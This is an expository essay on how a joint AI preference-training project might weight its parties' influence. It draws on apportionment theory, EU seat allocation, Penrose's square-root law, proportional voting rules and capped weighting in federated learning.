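### The Balinski–Young impossibility theorem

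Hamilton's method always gives each party its exact share rounded up or down, but it is subject to the paradoxes. Divisor methods avoid the paradoxes but can break that rounding rule. Balinski and Young proved that no method can always follow the rule and also avoid the population paradox when there are at least four parties and at least three more places than parties. For five parties, the theorem applies when there are eight or more places.

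The proof constructs two situations that a method cannot handle consistently. The version below adapts it to eight places and five new parties, P to T. It assumes that a party with more data never gets fewer places than one with less. Peters describes this condition as mild and unnecessary.

| Party | Comparisons, first year | Exact share | Comparisons, second year | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
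| P | 626,250 | 5.01 | 628,425 | 3.99 |
| Q | 83,750 | 0.67 | 315,000 | 2.00 |
| R | 83,750 | 0.67 | 78,750 | 0.50 |
| S | 81,250 | 0.65 | 80,325 | 0.51 |
| T | 125,000 | 1.00 | 157,500 | 1.00 |

In the first year, a method that stays within exact shares must give P at least five places and T exactly one. At most two remain for Q, R and S, so S, the smallest, gets none. In the second year, P can have at most four places, Q has exactly two and T has one. At least one place remains for R and S, and S must get one because it has more data than R. So P lost a place and S gained one even though P's data grew and S's shrank, which is the population paradox.

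In 1975 Balinski and Young designed a method that avoids the Alabama paradox but not the population paradox. It hands out places one at a time in Jefferson's order, but skips any party whose next place would take it above its exact share rounded up. On the eight-place panel, A would not get a fifth place, and C and D would tie for that place instead. By 1980 Balinski and Young no longer recommended the method.

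They had also come to doubt whether staying within exact shares is such a good rule. An error of one place matters little to a party with 25 places and a great deal to a party with one, but the rule treats both errors the same. Sometimes the only way to bring a large party back within its exact share is to take a place from a small party, to which that place matters far more.

Balinski and Young chose Webster's method. In practice, it extremely rarely gives a state anything other than its exact share rounded up or down, and it is the only divisor method under which moving a place from one state to another can never bring both closer to their exact shares. They also found it the least biased. Their analysis of the historical data showed that Huntington–Hill consistently favours small states, although a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had called it neutral between large and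 small states in 1929.

The choice of method depends largely on how often the project will repeat the calculation. The paradoxes appear only when one allocation is compared with another, so a committee that the parties appoint once can use Hamilton's method, which is easy to explain and cannot give A five places out of eight. Webster's method is better for a panel that the project reappoints every year as volumes change and parties join.

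### Giving small parties more than their exact share

All these methods aim for proportionality and depart from it only through rounding. The European Parliament departs from it deliberately. The EU treaties require degressive proportionality, which means that a larger country gets more seats than a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people. The treaties also set a minimum of six seats and a maximum of 96 per country, and limit the whole Parliament to 751. For the 2024–2029 term, the European Council (2023) allotted 720 seats, with 96 for Germany and six each for Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta.

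Governments have usually settled the numbers by negotiation. Balinski and Young describe the agreement of 1976, which gave West Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and France 81 seats each, although West Germany had eight million more people than France. In 2011 the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee asked a group of mathematicians for a formula that would end the bargaining. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats in the European Parliament*, set out their answer, the Cambridge Compromise. For a country with population p,

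seats = the smaller of 96 and (5 + p/d, rounded up)

Every country receives five base seats plus its population divided by d, rounded up. As in the earlier methods, the divisor d is adjusted until the seats add up to the size of the Parliament. Rounding up guarantees even the smallest country a sixth seat. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* explains that both stages help small countries, because the base ignores population and rounding up adds a slight bias in the same direction.

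The group also had to fix the definition of degressive proportionality. The Parliament's 2007 wording applied to whole seats, and whole seats cannot always satisfy it. Grimmett and colleagues imagine a parliament of 105 seats for Greece, Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which all have between 10 and 11.4 million people. Each country gets 21 seats. If the parliament adds one seat, it has to go to Greece, the largest. But each Greek member then represents about 514,000 people and each Belgian member about 516,000, so the larger country has fewer people per member, which the definition forbids. The group proposed applying the condition before rounding, and the European Council's definition now does this.

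The EU has not adopted the formula itself. The European Council asked the Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026, and an allocation for the 2029–2034 term by the end of 2027 if possible. According to Agence Europe, the two members who drafted the committee's resolution in January 2024 offered criteria but no formula. Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* lists 268 amendments tabled the following month. Subotić and Dimitrov (2026) found in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* that there was still no binding formula in January 2026, and they expected political bargaining to decide the next allocation.

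A joint project could use the same design. For example, a panel of 20 could give each party one base place and a further place for every 75,000 comparisons it contributes, with a maximum of six places per party.

| Party | Exact share of 20 | 1 + quotient | Places | Comparisons per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 | 7.40 | 6 (capped from 8) | 80,000 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.20 | 5 | 48,000 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.13 | 4 | 40,000 |
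| D | 1.6 | 2.07 | 3 | 26,667 |
| E | 0.8 | 1.53 | 2 | 20,000 |

A drops from nearly half the panel to less than a third, and E has two seats when it might have had one or none. Degressive proportionality rules out some allocations but allows an unlimited number of others, from almost equal to almost proportional, including those based on the square root of volume. It therefore doesn't settle whether E deserves two seats. The base, the maximum and the size of the panel are political choices, and fixing them in a formula only keeps the parties from reopening them at every reallocation.

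The EU's handling of new members may be more useful to a joint project than its formula. When Croatia joined in 2013, transitional arrangements had already put the Parliament three seats above its limit. Croatia still received 12 additional seats until the next election, and no other country lost a seat before then. The 2014 allocation then reduced Germany to 96 seats and took one from each of twelve other countries. A project that admits a party halfway through a panel's term could add places at once and recalculate the allocation later.

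### Proportionality across many questions

A panel can be proportional and still decide everything by majority. If the eight members vote as their parties wish and the same five always agree, the other three never win. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), therefore applies proportionality to decisions instead of seats. In his example, 60 percent of the people who compare a model's responses dislike emojis and 40 percent like them. If the developers settle each prompt separately, the majority wins every time, and all the resulting training data steers the model away from emojis. Under a proportional rule, the minority would win on about 40 percent of the prompts.

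Such a rule has to take past wins into account. Peters suggests one that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in 1894. In each round, voters mark the options they approve of, and the rule favours options whose supporters have approved of few decisions so far. When two groups always disagree, this amounts to dividing each group's size by one more than its number of past wins and letting the group with the higher result decide. The emoji example begins at 60 against 40, so the majority decides the first prompt. The majority's figure then falls to 30, so the minority decides the second. The majority decides the third by 30 to 20. The groups are then tied at 20, so each decides one of the next two prompts, in either order. After five prompts, the majority has decided three and the minority two.

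This is Jefferson's method with prompts in place of seats. If all five parties wanted different responses to each of eight prompts, A would decide five, B two, C one, and D and E none, just as on the eight-place panel. But a model answers far more than eight prompts. D would decide its first by the twelfth prompt and E by the twenty-fifth, and rounding would matter less and less after that.

Parties seldom disagree about everything, and the rule counts a decision that several parties approve of as a win for all of them. Peters and two co-authors proved that if 30 percent of the voters always have at least one option that they all approve of, the rule satisfies them in at least 30 percent of the rounds. B, C and D together have 48 percent of the weight. If they agreed on every medical question, they would get their way on at least 48 percent of those questions. Under weighted majority rule,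 they would get their way on none of them if A and E opposed them.

The choice of rule appears to matter in practice. Peters and the same co-authors used a dataset of people's judgements about how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash to train a model of each participant's preferences, then let the models vote on new cases. Proportional rules produced decisions that reflected several moral outlooks, while rules similar to the Borda count followed the majority. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers was also more majoritarian than the proportional rules. Peters calls these results preliminary.

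In preference training, the rule needs to know which party made each comparison, and many datasets do not record this. Even if the rule produces a 60–40 mixture of labels, the proportions may be lost in later stages. A reward model fitted to those labels may be unable to distinguish the prompts labeled in favor of emojis from those labeled against them. It will then assign responses without emojis a 60 percent chance of being preferred, and at a beta of 0.1 the policy will leave emojis out 98 percent of the time. Peters lists whether proportionality is lost during reward fitting or reinforcement learning among the questions that researchers still have to test.

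Another of his proposals would apply the rule while the model is writing. Each party has its own language model, and the models vote on every token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step. This bypasses the shared reward model, but a party with little weight may win a few tokens and then lose control mid-sentence. The text the group has written so far also influences how each party's model votes. If a model was instructed to use emojis but the last several hundred tokens contain none, it may rate emojis as unlikely to fit and stop voting for them. Voting on whole sentences would keep each party's contributions coherent, but two models rarely propose the same sentence, so the vote would seldom reveal where the parties agree.

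Proportionality also suits some questions better than others. Emojis in 40 percent of responses are a tolerable compromise. On the medicine question, a proportional rule would tell some users to see a doctor and give others the considerations, depending on which party's turn it was to decide. If D is wrong about a drug's maximum dose, it should not get 8 percent of the answers just because it supplied 8 percent of the data. Comparisons mix judgements about which response is correct with judgements about which one people like, and Peters leaves open what proportionality should mean for the mixture.

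## Should weight follow data, parties or people?

Every apportionment method starts with a share for each party, and the five parties' shares have so far come from their data. A joint project could instead start with equal shares, or with shares based on the number of people each party represents. The case for each depends on what the comparisons are for.

### Accuracy

Suppose all the comparisons are noisy measurements of one quantity, such as how much clearer one explanation is than another. If the measurements are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and the goal is to minimize expected error, then each party's weight should be proportional to the amount of data it contributes.

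If a single reading has variance s², the average of party k's readings has variance vₖ = s²/nₖ, and the combined estimate has variance Σₖ wₖ²vₖ. Moving a small amount of weight from party j to party k changes that variance in proportion to wₖvₖ − wⱼvⱼ. At the minimum, no such move reduces the variance, so wₖvₖ must be the same for every party, which makes each weight proportional to 1/vₖ. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. Since 1/vₖ = nₖ/s² and s² is the same for every party, wₖ = nₖ/n.

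This result does not cover parties that disagree, because they are not measuring the same quantity. It can also fail on factual questions. If A's annotators all follow the same mistaken guideline, the mistake recurs across their 480,000 comparisons and does not average out.

Researchers who pool medical trials have the same problem, because a treatment may really work better in one hospital than in another. Their random-effects model gives each party a true value of its own, θₖ = μ + uₖ, where μ is the average over parties and uₖ is party k's departure from it, with variance τ². The average of party k's comparisons then misses μ for two reasons, noise and real difference, and has variance τ² + s²/nₖ. Inverse-variance weighting now gives

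wₖ ∝ 1 / (τ² + s²/nₖ) ∝ nₖ / (nₖ + K), where K = s²/τ²

The weights for the five parties depend heavily on K, the data volume at which a party's noise variance equals the variance between parties.

| Party | K = 0 | K = 8,000 | K = 80,000 | K = 800,000 | K unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 20.8% | 24.1% | 25.3% | 24% |
| C | 20% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 16% |
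| D | 20% | 19.6% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 8% |
| E | 20% | 17.9% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 4% |

When noise is much larger than the differences between parties, K is very large and the formula weights each party roughly in proportion to its data. As those differences grow relative to the noise, K falls toward zero and the parties' weights become nearly equal.

A rough estimate of K for a real project starts with the variance of a comparison, which is at most 0.25 because there are two possible outcomes. If the parties' support for a response typically varies by 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.01 and K is only 25, so the weights should be almost equal on one question that every party has judged thousands of times. K rises to 80,000 if the parties spread their comparisons evenly over 3,200 unrelated questions, because E then has only 12 or 13 comparisons on each. Volume matters for accuracy mainly because the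 data have to cover so many questions. A model that applies what it learns from one question to others needs less data on each, so the weights would move back towards equality.

The formula estimates μ, the preference of an average party, which counts each party once by definition, so it doesn't show that equal weights are fair. If the project wanted to know what the average person prefers, it would have to weight the parties' estimates by population, however noisy some of them were. The project has to decide which average it wants before it can use statistics to choose the weights.

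The average party's preference may not suit any actual party either. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) used the same two variances to study federated learning, and worked out the best model for each party if it can combine everyone's estimates as it likes. That model is in effect a mix of the party's own estimate, with weight nₖ/(nₖ + K), and the estimate of μ. With a K of 80,000, the weight is 86 percent for A and 33 percent for E. Since the estimate of μ also draws on the party's own data, A would take about 90 percent of its model from its own data in total and E about 40 percent, so a single shared model cannot satisfy both.

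### Influence as payment for data

Comparisons cost money, and a party that supplies more of them usually improves the model for everyone. If it gets no more influence than a party that supplies very few, it may withhold its data or leave, and the others will be worse off. On this argument, a project should give more weight to parties that supply more data, even if nobody deserves extra influence.

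Donahue and Kleinberg's formulas can check this threat. The table gives each party's expected squared error, where lower is better. The error is the difference between the model's value and the party's own true preference, and its expected square is given in units of the variance between parties.

| Party | K = 800,000: alone | Data-proportional | Per-party | K = 80,000: alone | Data-proportional | Per-party |
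|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 1.16 | 2.40 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| B | 3.33 | 1.64 | 2.40 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| C | 5.00 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| D | 10.00 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| E | 20.00 | 2.04 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.96 |

When K is 800,000, the argument for data-proportional weighting is very strong. Per-party weighting would give A a worse model than it could train alone, so A would leave, and the error for each of the other four would rise from 2.40 to 3.15. Even E gets a better model under data-proportional weighting, because noise harms it more than A's influence does.

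With a K of 80,000, A, B and C do better alone under either scheme, so giving A more influence would not be enough to keep it in the group. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when every party has more data than K, no group can train a model with data-proportional weights that is better for every member than training alone. Small parties may also want a large one to stay out. In one of their examples, K is 10, two parties have 5 samples each and a third has 25. The small parties' error is 1.5 if they train as a pair and 1.55 if the large one joins them.

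These results concern averages and linear regressions, and they assume that each party cares only about its expected error. But they suggest another way to reward contributors. If each party can blend the shared model with one of its own, no party gains by leaving to train alone. A project could reward A with a private copy, or with money, and use other grounds to decide who controls the public model.

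The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explicitly ties influence to contribution. A member's quota sets how much it must pay in and how many votes it gets beyond a fixed basic number. When Beijing Review (2010) described the system, each member had 250 basic votes, plus one for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) of its quota. Basic votes raised the total of a member with a quota of SDR 20 million from 200 to 450, but they were negligible for a member with a quota in the billions.

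A fixed number of basic votes matters less as quotas grow. In 2008 the IMF proposed to increase basic votes and hold their share of all votes constant, as part of a package meant partly to give low-income countries more voice. The agreed share was 5.502 percent, according to an IMF quota table (2010).

In the five-party example, dividing 5.502 percent of the weight equally and the rest by volume would raise E's weight from 4 to 4.9 percent and lower A's from 48 to 46.5 percent, but nobody's voting power on two-response questions would change. A larger equal portion could hurt E. If the project divided 20 percent of the weight equally, E's weight would rise to 7.2 percent, but E would become a null party because A and E together would have 49.6 percent against 50.4 for B, C and D.

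Critics of volume weighting reply that volume often reflects wealth. A company with a popular product collects comparisons from its users almost for free, while a clinic has to pay its staff to write them. Stanford compares a senior professor who writes 800 words per review with a postdoc who works 60 hours a week and writes 400. A system that uses length as a measure of care will learn mostly from the professor. It will then serve the professor better and so receive more of the professor's data. In Stanford's simple model of this loop, a 10 percent advantage can grow to 40 percent in 15 rounds.

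A defender can accept all of this, because the incentive argument does not need volume to be a sign of merit. But if weight is a reward for improving the model, it should reflect how much the data improve it. With a K of 80,000, one more comparison from E adds about 22 times as much precision to the estimate of μ as one more from A. Incentives therefore support a weight that rises quickly for the first comparisons and then levels off, rather than one proportional to data volume.

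### Equal standing of parties

Per-party weighting has a simple political justification. The parties are separate bodies with no authority over one another, and each will have to live with the model, so none has a reason to accept a smaller say merely because another owns more data. The US Senate and the UN General Assembly give each state or country an equal say, although, as Gelman and colleagues point out, this leaves the people of large states and countries underrepresented.

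The main objection to giving each party equal weight is that people in small parties get more influence than people in large ones. Suppose party A represents 4 million people, B 1 million, C 9 million, D 16 million and E 25 million. If each party has 20 percent of the weight, a person in B has 25 times the share of a person in E.

Some parties can argue that they represent more than a number of people. A hospital may bring a clinical tradition to the project, and a government has legal duties that do not shrink with its population. This is a good argument when the joint decision concerns the parties as institutions, for example how they may use one another's data. It is much weaker when they are deciding how a public model should talk to 55 million people. Giving parties equal weight also requires a rule about what counts as a party, since a party could otherwise double its weight by splitting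 in two.

### Equal standing of people

If people are to count equally, the right weights depend on whether the project counts their preferences directly or through delegates. VoxEU's *Poland's square root-ness* makes this distinction for the European Union. Proportional representation would give every citizen equal power in an EU-wide referendum, but in the Council of Ministers, citizens choose governments, which then vote.

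Pooling raw comparisons resembles the referendum, because each comparison enters the total separately. Each party's total weight should then be proportional to its population, provided that its annotators are a fair sample of its people. In the example, E would get 45.5 percent and A 7.3 percent, and each of E's comparisons would count 75 times as much as one of A's. Such unequal weights reduce precision. If the parties agreed, the estimate from the project's million comparisons would be about as precise as one from 156,000 equally weighted comparisons.

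The two-step case arises when each party acts as a bloc and submits only its majority view. Penrose worked out the consequences in 1946. Take a party that represents n people, an odd number, who choose between two responses by tossing fair coins. One person decides the party's view only if the other n − 1 people split evenly. The probability of that is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ √(2 / (πn))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a, and the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. For B's million people the probability is about 1 in 1,250, and for E's 25 million it is about 1 in 6,270. E has 25 times as many people, but each of them is only five times less likely to decide the party's view.

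A person changes the joint outcome when their vote decides their party's view and that view decides the outcome. Under Penrose's assumptions these events are independent, so the person's power is the probability of deciding the party's view multiplied by the party's voting power. In a party of n people, that probability is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Penrose's square-root law therefore gives everyone the same power by making each party's voting power proportional to √n.

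| Party | Comparisons | People represented | Share by population | Share by square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480,000 | 4 million | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| B | 240,000 | 1 million | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| C | 160,000 | 9 million | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| D | 80,000 | 16 million | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| E | 40,000 | 25 million | 45.5% | 33.3% |

Penrose's derivation does not use data volume. A project that set weights by the square roots of the parties' data volumes would give A 33.5 percent and E 9.7 percent. It might have another reason for this compromise, but Penrose's argument would not support it, because a party whose annotators work longer hours produces more data without representing more people.

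According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, Penrose proposed the law for the UN General Assembly, at a time when many people hoped that the United Nations would grow into a federal world government. The law can also be justified without reference to individual power. *The Fate of the Square Root Law for Correlated Voting* explains that weights proportional to the square root of population minimize the expected gap between a council's decisions and the popular vote, again provided that people vote independently.

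The law sets a target for voting power, but using the square-root shares as weights may not produce it when there are few parties. With those weights, the five parties' Penrose–Banzhaf powers would be 0.625 for E, 0.375 each for C and D, and 0.125 each for A and B. A would have the same power as B, although its target is twice B's.

Sometimes no voting weights bring each group's power close to the target. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) recounts an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which an odd number of legislators represent groups of equal size and one more represents a smaller group. The smaller group has too much power if its legislator gets a full vote, and no power if the legislator gets anything less.

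### When members of a party think alike

Real people influence one another and share circumstances, so their votes are not the independent coin tosses that Penrose's model assumes. Gelman and colleagues analysed election results and found that margins hardly shrank as electorates grew. This implies that a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/n⁰·⁹, where n is the number of voters, which is much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. If the chance falls in proportion to 1/n, a party with four times as many people needs four times the power, not twice, to give each person equal influence. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights give people in large jurisdictions too little power.

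Many questions about a model's behaviour also have more than two answers, such as how cautious it should be with medical advice, on a scale from blunt to extremely careful. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) studied choices of this kind in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*. They assume that each person has a favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further away they are. Each party's delegate takes the position of the party's median member, and the council adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. That position beats every other in a weighted majority vote, so a reward model would also rank it first if the developers kept only the majority's choice on each pair of positions.

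A person is the median of a party of n people with probability 1/n, so equal influence for everyone requires that each party's chance of holding the deciding position be proportional to n. Suppose first that everyone's favourite point comes from the same distribution, whatever their party. A party with four times as many people then has a median that typically lies twice as close to the centre of opinion, so with equal weights its delegate is about twice as likely to hold the deciding position. Doubling the party's weight doubles that chance again, giving the required factor of four. Weights proportional to the square root of party size are therefore fair here too, though for a different reason from Penrose's.

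If all members of a party also share a component of opinion, such as the effect of a common language or health system, that component moves every party's median by a similar amount, whatever the party's size. The large party's delegate therefore loses the advantage of sitting near the centre. Only the weights can then give larger parties more influence, so fair weights are close to proportional to population.

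In parties of a million people, even a small shared component in members' opinions is enough to make square-root weights unfair to large parties. If opinions follow a bell curve, individual differences give the median of such a party a variance of only about 1.6 millionths of the variance between individuals. A shared component with a thousandth of the individual variance adds more than 600 times as much variance to the median.

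In a 2016 paper, Kurz, Maaser and Napel turn this into a rule that also works for a small number of parties. They make each party's Shapley–Shubik index, instead of its weight, proportional to its population. In their example, four constituencies have 42, 25, 24 and 9 percent of the people. Using these shares as weights gives the largest constituency an index of 50 percent and the others 16.7 percent each. Weights of 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent give indices of 41.7, 25, 25 and 8.3 percent, which are much closer to the population shares.

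They leave open whether a constitution should take such similarity into account, since building today's divisions into permanent rules may seem wrong. They suggest that square-root weights may suit a federation whose people move around a lot, while linear weights may suit a union of nations. A joint project between countries or language communities looks more like the union, and one between companies with overlapping customers may look more like the federation.

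### Evidence or authority

Developers do not always ask for people's preferences because of whose they are, although all the arguments about people assume that this is why those preferences should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who compare responses. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, so that their answer gives the developers a reason to comply even if the developers disagree with it.

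The same pipeline can hardly serve all of these roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Coyne considers this check sensible if annotators stand in for the developers but self-defeating if they represent the public. Similarly, agreement among annotators is a good sign when the question has a correct answer, but annotators who represent a divided population ought to disagree.

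This affects the accuracy argument, because s² does not distinguish mistakes from disagreement within a party. If a project measured each party's noise separately and gave noisy parties less weight, it would penalise a party whose members honestly differ. That may be reasonable for questions about drug doses, but it is hard to defend for questions about politics.

Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities of a response. Checking whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence from people with the relevant knowledge. Judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about a community's standards, so the annotators should mirror that community. Deciding whether the model should take a stance on a disputed election, or refuse to answer, requires the authority to decide, even if there is a fact of the matter. Tone can mostly be left to the developers, who have a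 legitimate interest in how their product sounds, but a joint project has several developers, who have to agree on the tone they want.

For the five parties, this division means that different arguments about weights apply to different questions. Volume and expertise matter for doses, and the random-effects formula guards against errors that one party's annotators share. Population matters for community standards and political questions. Volume does not give a party authority on any of these questions. On Coyne's account, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developers have agreed to be bound by them. E's annotators, with 40,000 comparisons, could meet the first condition even if A's, with 480,000, do not.

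Separate pipelines still have to feed one model, so someone must decide how to weigh correctness against tone or inoffensiveness. Coyne again asks whether that decision needs evidence or authority. This is consistent, but it means that a joint project cannot leave the overall balance to its engineers as a technical detail. Coyne also warns against claiming that annotators have one role while using them in another. If a project said that its model reflected the judgement of several countries' citizens, but screened out annotators who disagreed with its staff, it would appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping control.

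*Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, offers some evidence on how people react to unequal power over a model. The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States and showed them GPT-4's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The participants discussed the description with a chatbot and in groups, then had 48 hours to vote on four options: keeping the model as it was, making it give more specific facts, adding a way for users to give feedback, or having it analyse the speakers' emotions.

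The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four voting systems. In two of them, everyone had the same number of voting tokens. In the other two, a fifth of the participants held 80 percent of the tokens. One system in each pair used ordinary weighted voting, and the other used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens give two votes.

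| Voting system | Average share of tokens for more specific facts | Average satisfaction with the process (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 43.0% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 32.7% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal power | 39.4% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 40.4% | 3.93 |

Unequal power did not make people less satisfied overall, but they did notice it. They rated political equality about 0.8 points higher on the five-point scale when power was equal. An approval score for the whole process could therefore hide an objection to how the project distributes power.

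Each group had only 26 to 30 people, so small differences in these figures mean little. "More specific facts" was the most popular option in all four groups, so few participants had reason to feel that a powerful minority had overruled them. The experiment would be a harder test if the people with 80 percent of the tokens had wanted something the rest opposed. Some participants doubted that the developers would act on the vote.

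## Capped weights, and the schemes compared on one example

If the parties cannot agree whether to weight contributions by data volume or give every party equal weight, they can compromise by capping how much of each party's volume counts. Engineers have used caps for years to protect users' privacy and to keep large datasets from dominating small ones. Neither purpose involves voting, so a cap that serves both well can still leave a small party with no power.

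### A ceiling on volume

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built a ceiling into federated averaging. Their running example was a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, and they wanted to train it without revealing whether any particular person's typing had gone into it. A user with nₖ examples gets the weight

wₖ = min(nₖ / ŵ, 1)

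where ŵ is the ceiling, in examples per user. Someone with half that many examples gets a weight of ½, and everyone at or above the ceiling gets 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the capped weighting used for the five parties, because min(nₖ/ŵ, 1) equals min(nₖ, ŵ)/ŵ and the ŵ cancels out.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the language model T5, applies the same formula to datasets instead of users. Without a ceiling, unlabelled text would have made up nearly all of the training data. Even with that text left out, English–French translation and other very large tasks would have crowded out the smaller ones. The best ceiling differed from task to task. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, peaked with a ceiling of about 262,000 examples and scores on reading comprehension with about a million,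 while French translation was still improving at two million. Equal weights did much worse on most tasks, scoring 76.1 on GLUE against 81.7 for the best ceiling, perhaps because the model saw the small datasets so often that it memorised them. *ExT5* (2021) mixed 107 tasks with a ceiling of 300,000 examples each.

A server can enforce a ceiling by discarding the surplus data or by keeping all of it and giving each comparison less weight. Keeping it preserves more precision. At a ceiling of 160,000, discarding would leave the five parties with 600,000 comparisons, while keeping everything at reduced weight would be as precise as 818,000 equally weighted comparisons if the parties agreed with one another. Discarding has an advantage in federated training, though, because A then takes fewer local steps and its effective weight in uncorrected training falls from 51.6 to 30.2 percent.

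A ceiling on total volume does not limit a party's share of any one subject. With a ceiling of 250,000, E's weight on alcohol would rise from 71 to 77 percent, because the ceiling shrinks A's contribution on every subject and leaves E's unchanged. A separate ceiling of 5,000 comparisons per party on alcohol would reduce E's weight there to 34 percent.

### Limits on the size of an update

McMahan and colleagues also limited how far one user's data could move the model in a round. If an update Δ is longer than a limit S, their algorithm replaces it with

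Δ × min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

which has the same direction but length S. This can undo the advantage of taking many local steps. If A's update is twelve times as long as E's and S equals the length of E's, both end up the same length, and the declared weights apply again. But an update can also be long because a party strongly disagrees with the current model, and the limit shortens that one too. Ideally, according to McMahan and colleagues, nearly all updates would fall below S. A higher limit requires more privacy noise, however, so they chose S by experiment.

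Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, limit a party's pull according to how far its update lies from the combined one. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send arbitrary or malicious updates.) The pull grows with distance up to a threshold Tₖ and then stays constant. They set

Tₖ = T₀ + M / √nₖ

so the threshold is tighter for parties with more data. A large party's update should contain little noise, and if it still lies far from the others, Zhao and colleagues infer that it is probably faulty or hostile. The most that a party can pull is nₖTₖ, or T₀nₖ + M√nₖ. When T₀ is small, this grows roughly with the square root of volume. The inference is risky for preference data, because A's update may lie far from the others simply because A wants something else.

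### Limits on several parties together

Capping each party individually may not stop two or three large ones from dominating together. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) choose a ceiling at which the largest clients, making up a fraction α of the total, together hold no more than a share α* of the weight. They use the highest ceiling that meets this condition because it changes the reported volumes least.

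Suppose that the two largest of the five parties may hold at most half the weight between them. If the ceiling U lies between D's volume and C's, then A, B and C each count for U, and D and E add 120,000. The condition is

2U / (3U + 120,000) ≤ ½

which gives a ceiling of 120,000. Portnoy and colleagues wanted protection against clients that misreport their volume, but they also measured what truncation costs when everyone is honest. They trained models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaker as a client, and to recognise handwritten digits. Truncated weights were about as accurate as full weights, and ignoring volume altogether was worse.

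Kim and colleagues weight clients by volume within a group and give every group the same total weight. With G groups, party k's weight is

wₖ = (1/G) × nₖ / (total volume of k's group)

Their server discovers the groups during training by keeping several reward models and assigning each client to the one that best predicts its choices. It draws clients so that every group is equally likely to take part. In their simulation with four unequal groups, the model trained with all four groups in every round was right only 55 percent of the time before local training. After ten local steps, its accuracy was 92 percent, against 62 percent with ordinary sampling. Balancing the groups therefore helped clients that adapted their own copies, but it did not produce a single model that suited everyone.

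The choice of groups affects the weights as much as the formula does. If A forms one group, B and C another, and D and E a third, D's weight is 22.2 percent and C's is 13.3 percent, although C supplies twice as much data as D.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) proposes adjusting the weights during training, along with the model, and capping each client's share. Because the method minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses, it gives more weight to the clients whose data the model already fits best. With a cap of 25 percent, four of the five parties could receive 25 percent each, and the party with the highest loss could receive nothing. This makes sense for excluding corrupted data, but in a dispute over values it would exclude the party that disagreed most.

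### Bias and variance in choosing the ceiling

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, analysed the choice of ceiling under differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a given person's data went into it. The noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution that the ceiling allows. Let T be the ceiling and ε the privacy parameter, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the contributions xᵢ are simply added up, the expected error is at most

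T/ε + Σᵢ max(0, xᵢ − T)

The first term is noise, and the sum is the amount the ceiling cuts off. Raising T by one unit adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one unit from every contributor above the ceiling, so it lowers the bound as long as more than 1/ε contributors are above the ceiling. If ε is 0.01, the best ceiling by this bound is the hundredth-largest contribution, whether there are a thousand contributors or a million.

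Practitioners often used the median contribution instead. Amin and colleagues tested the median and the 95th percentile on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people and found that no fixed percentile works well at every level of privacy.

A trained model's error has three sources: bias from the changed weights, sampling error from the reduced data, and privacy noise. The bias disappears if all users are alike, because it makes no difference whose data the ceiling removes. Amin and colleagues found no ceiling that eliminates both bias and noise when users differ, even with unlimited data.

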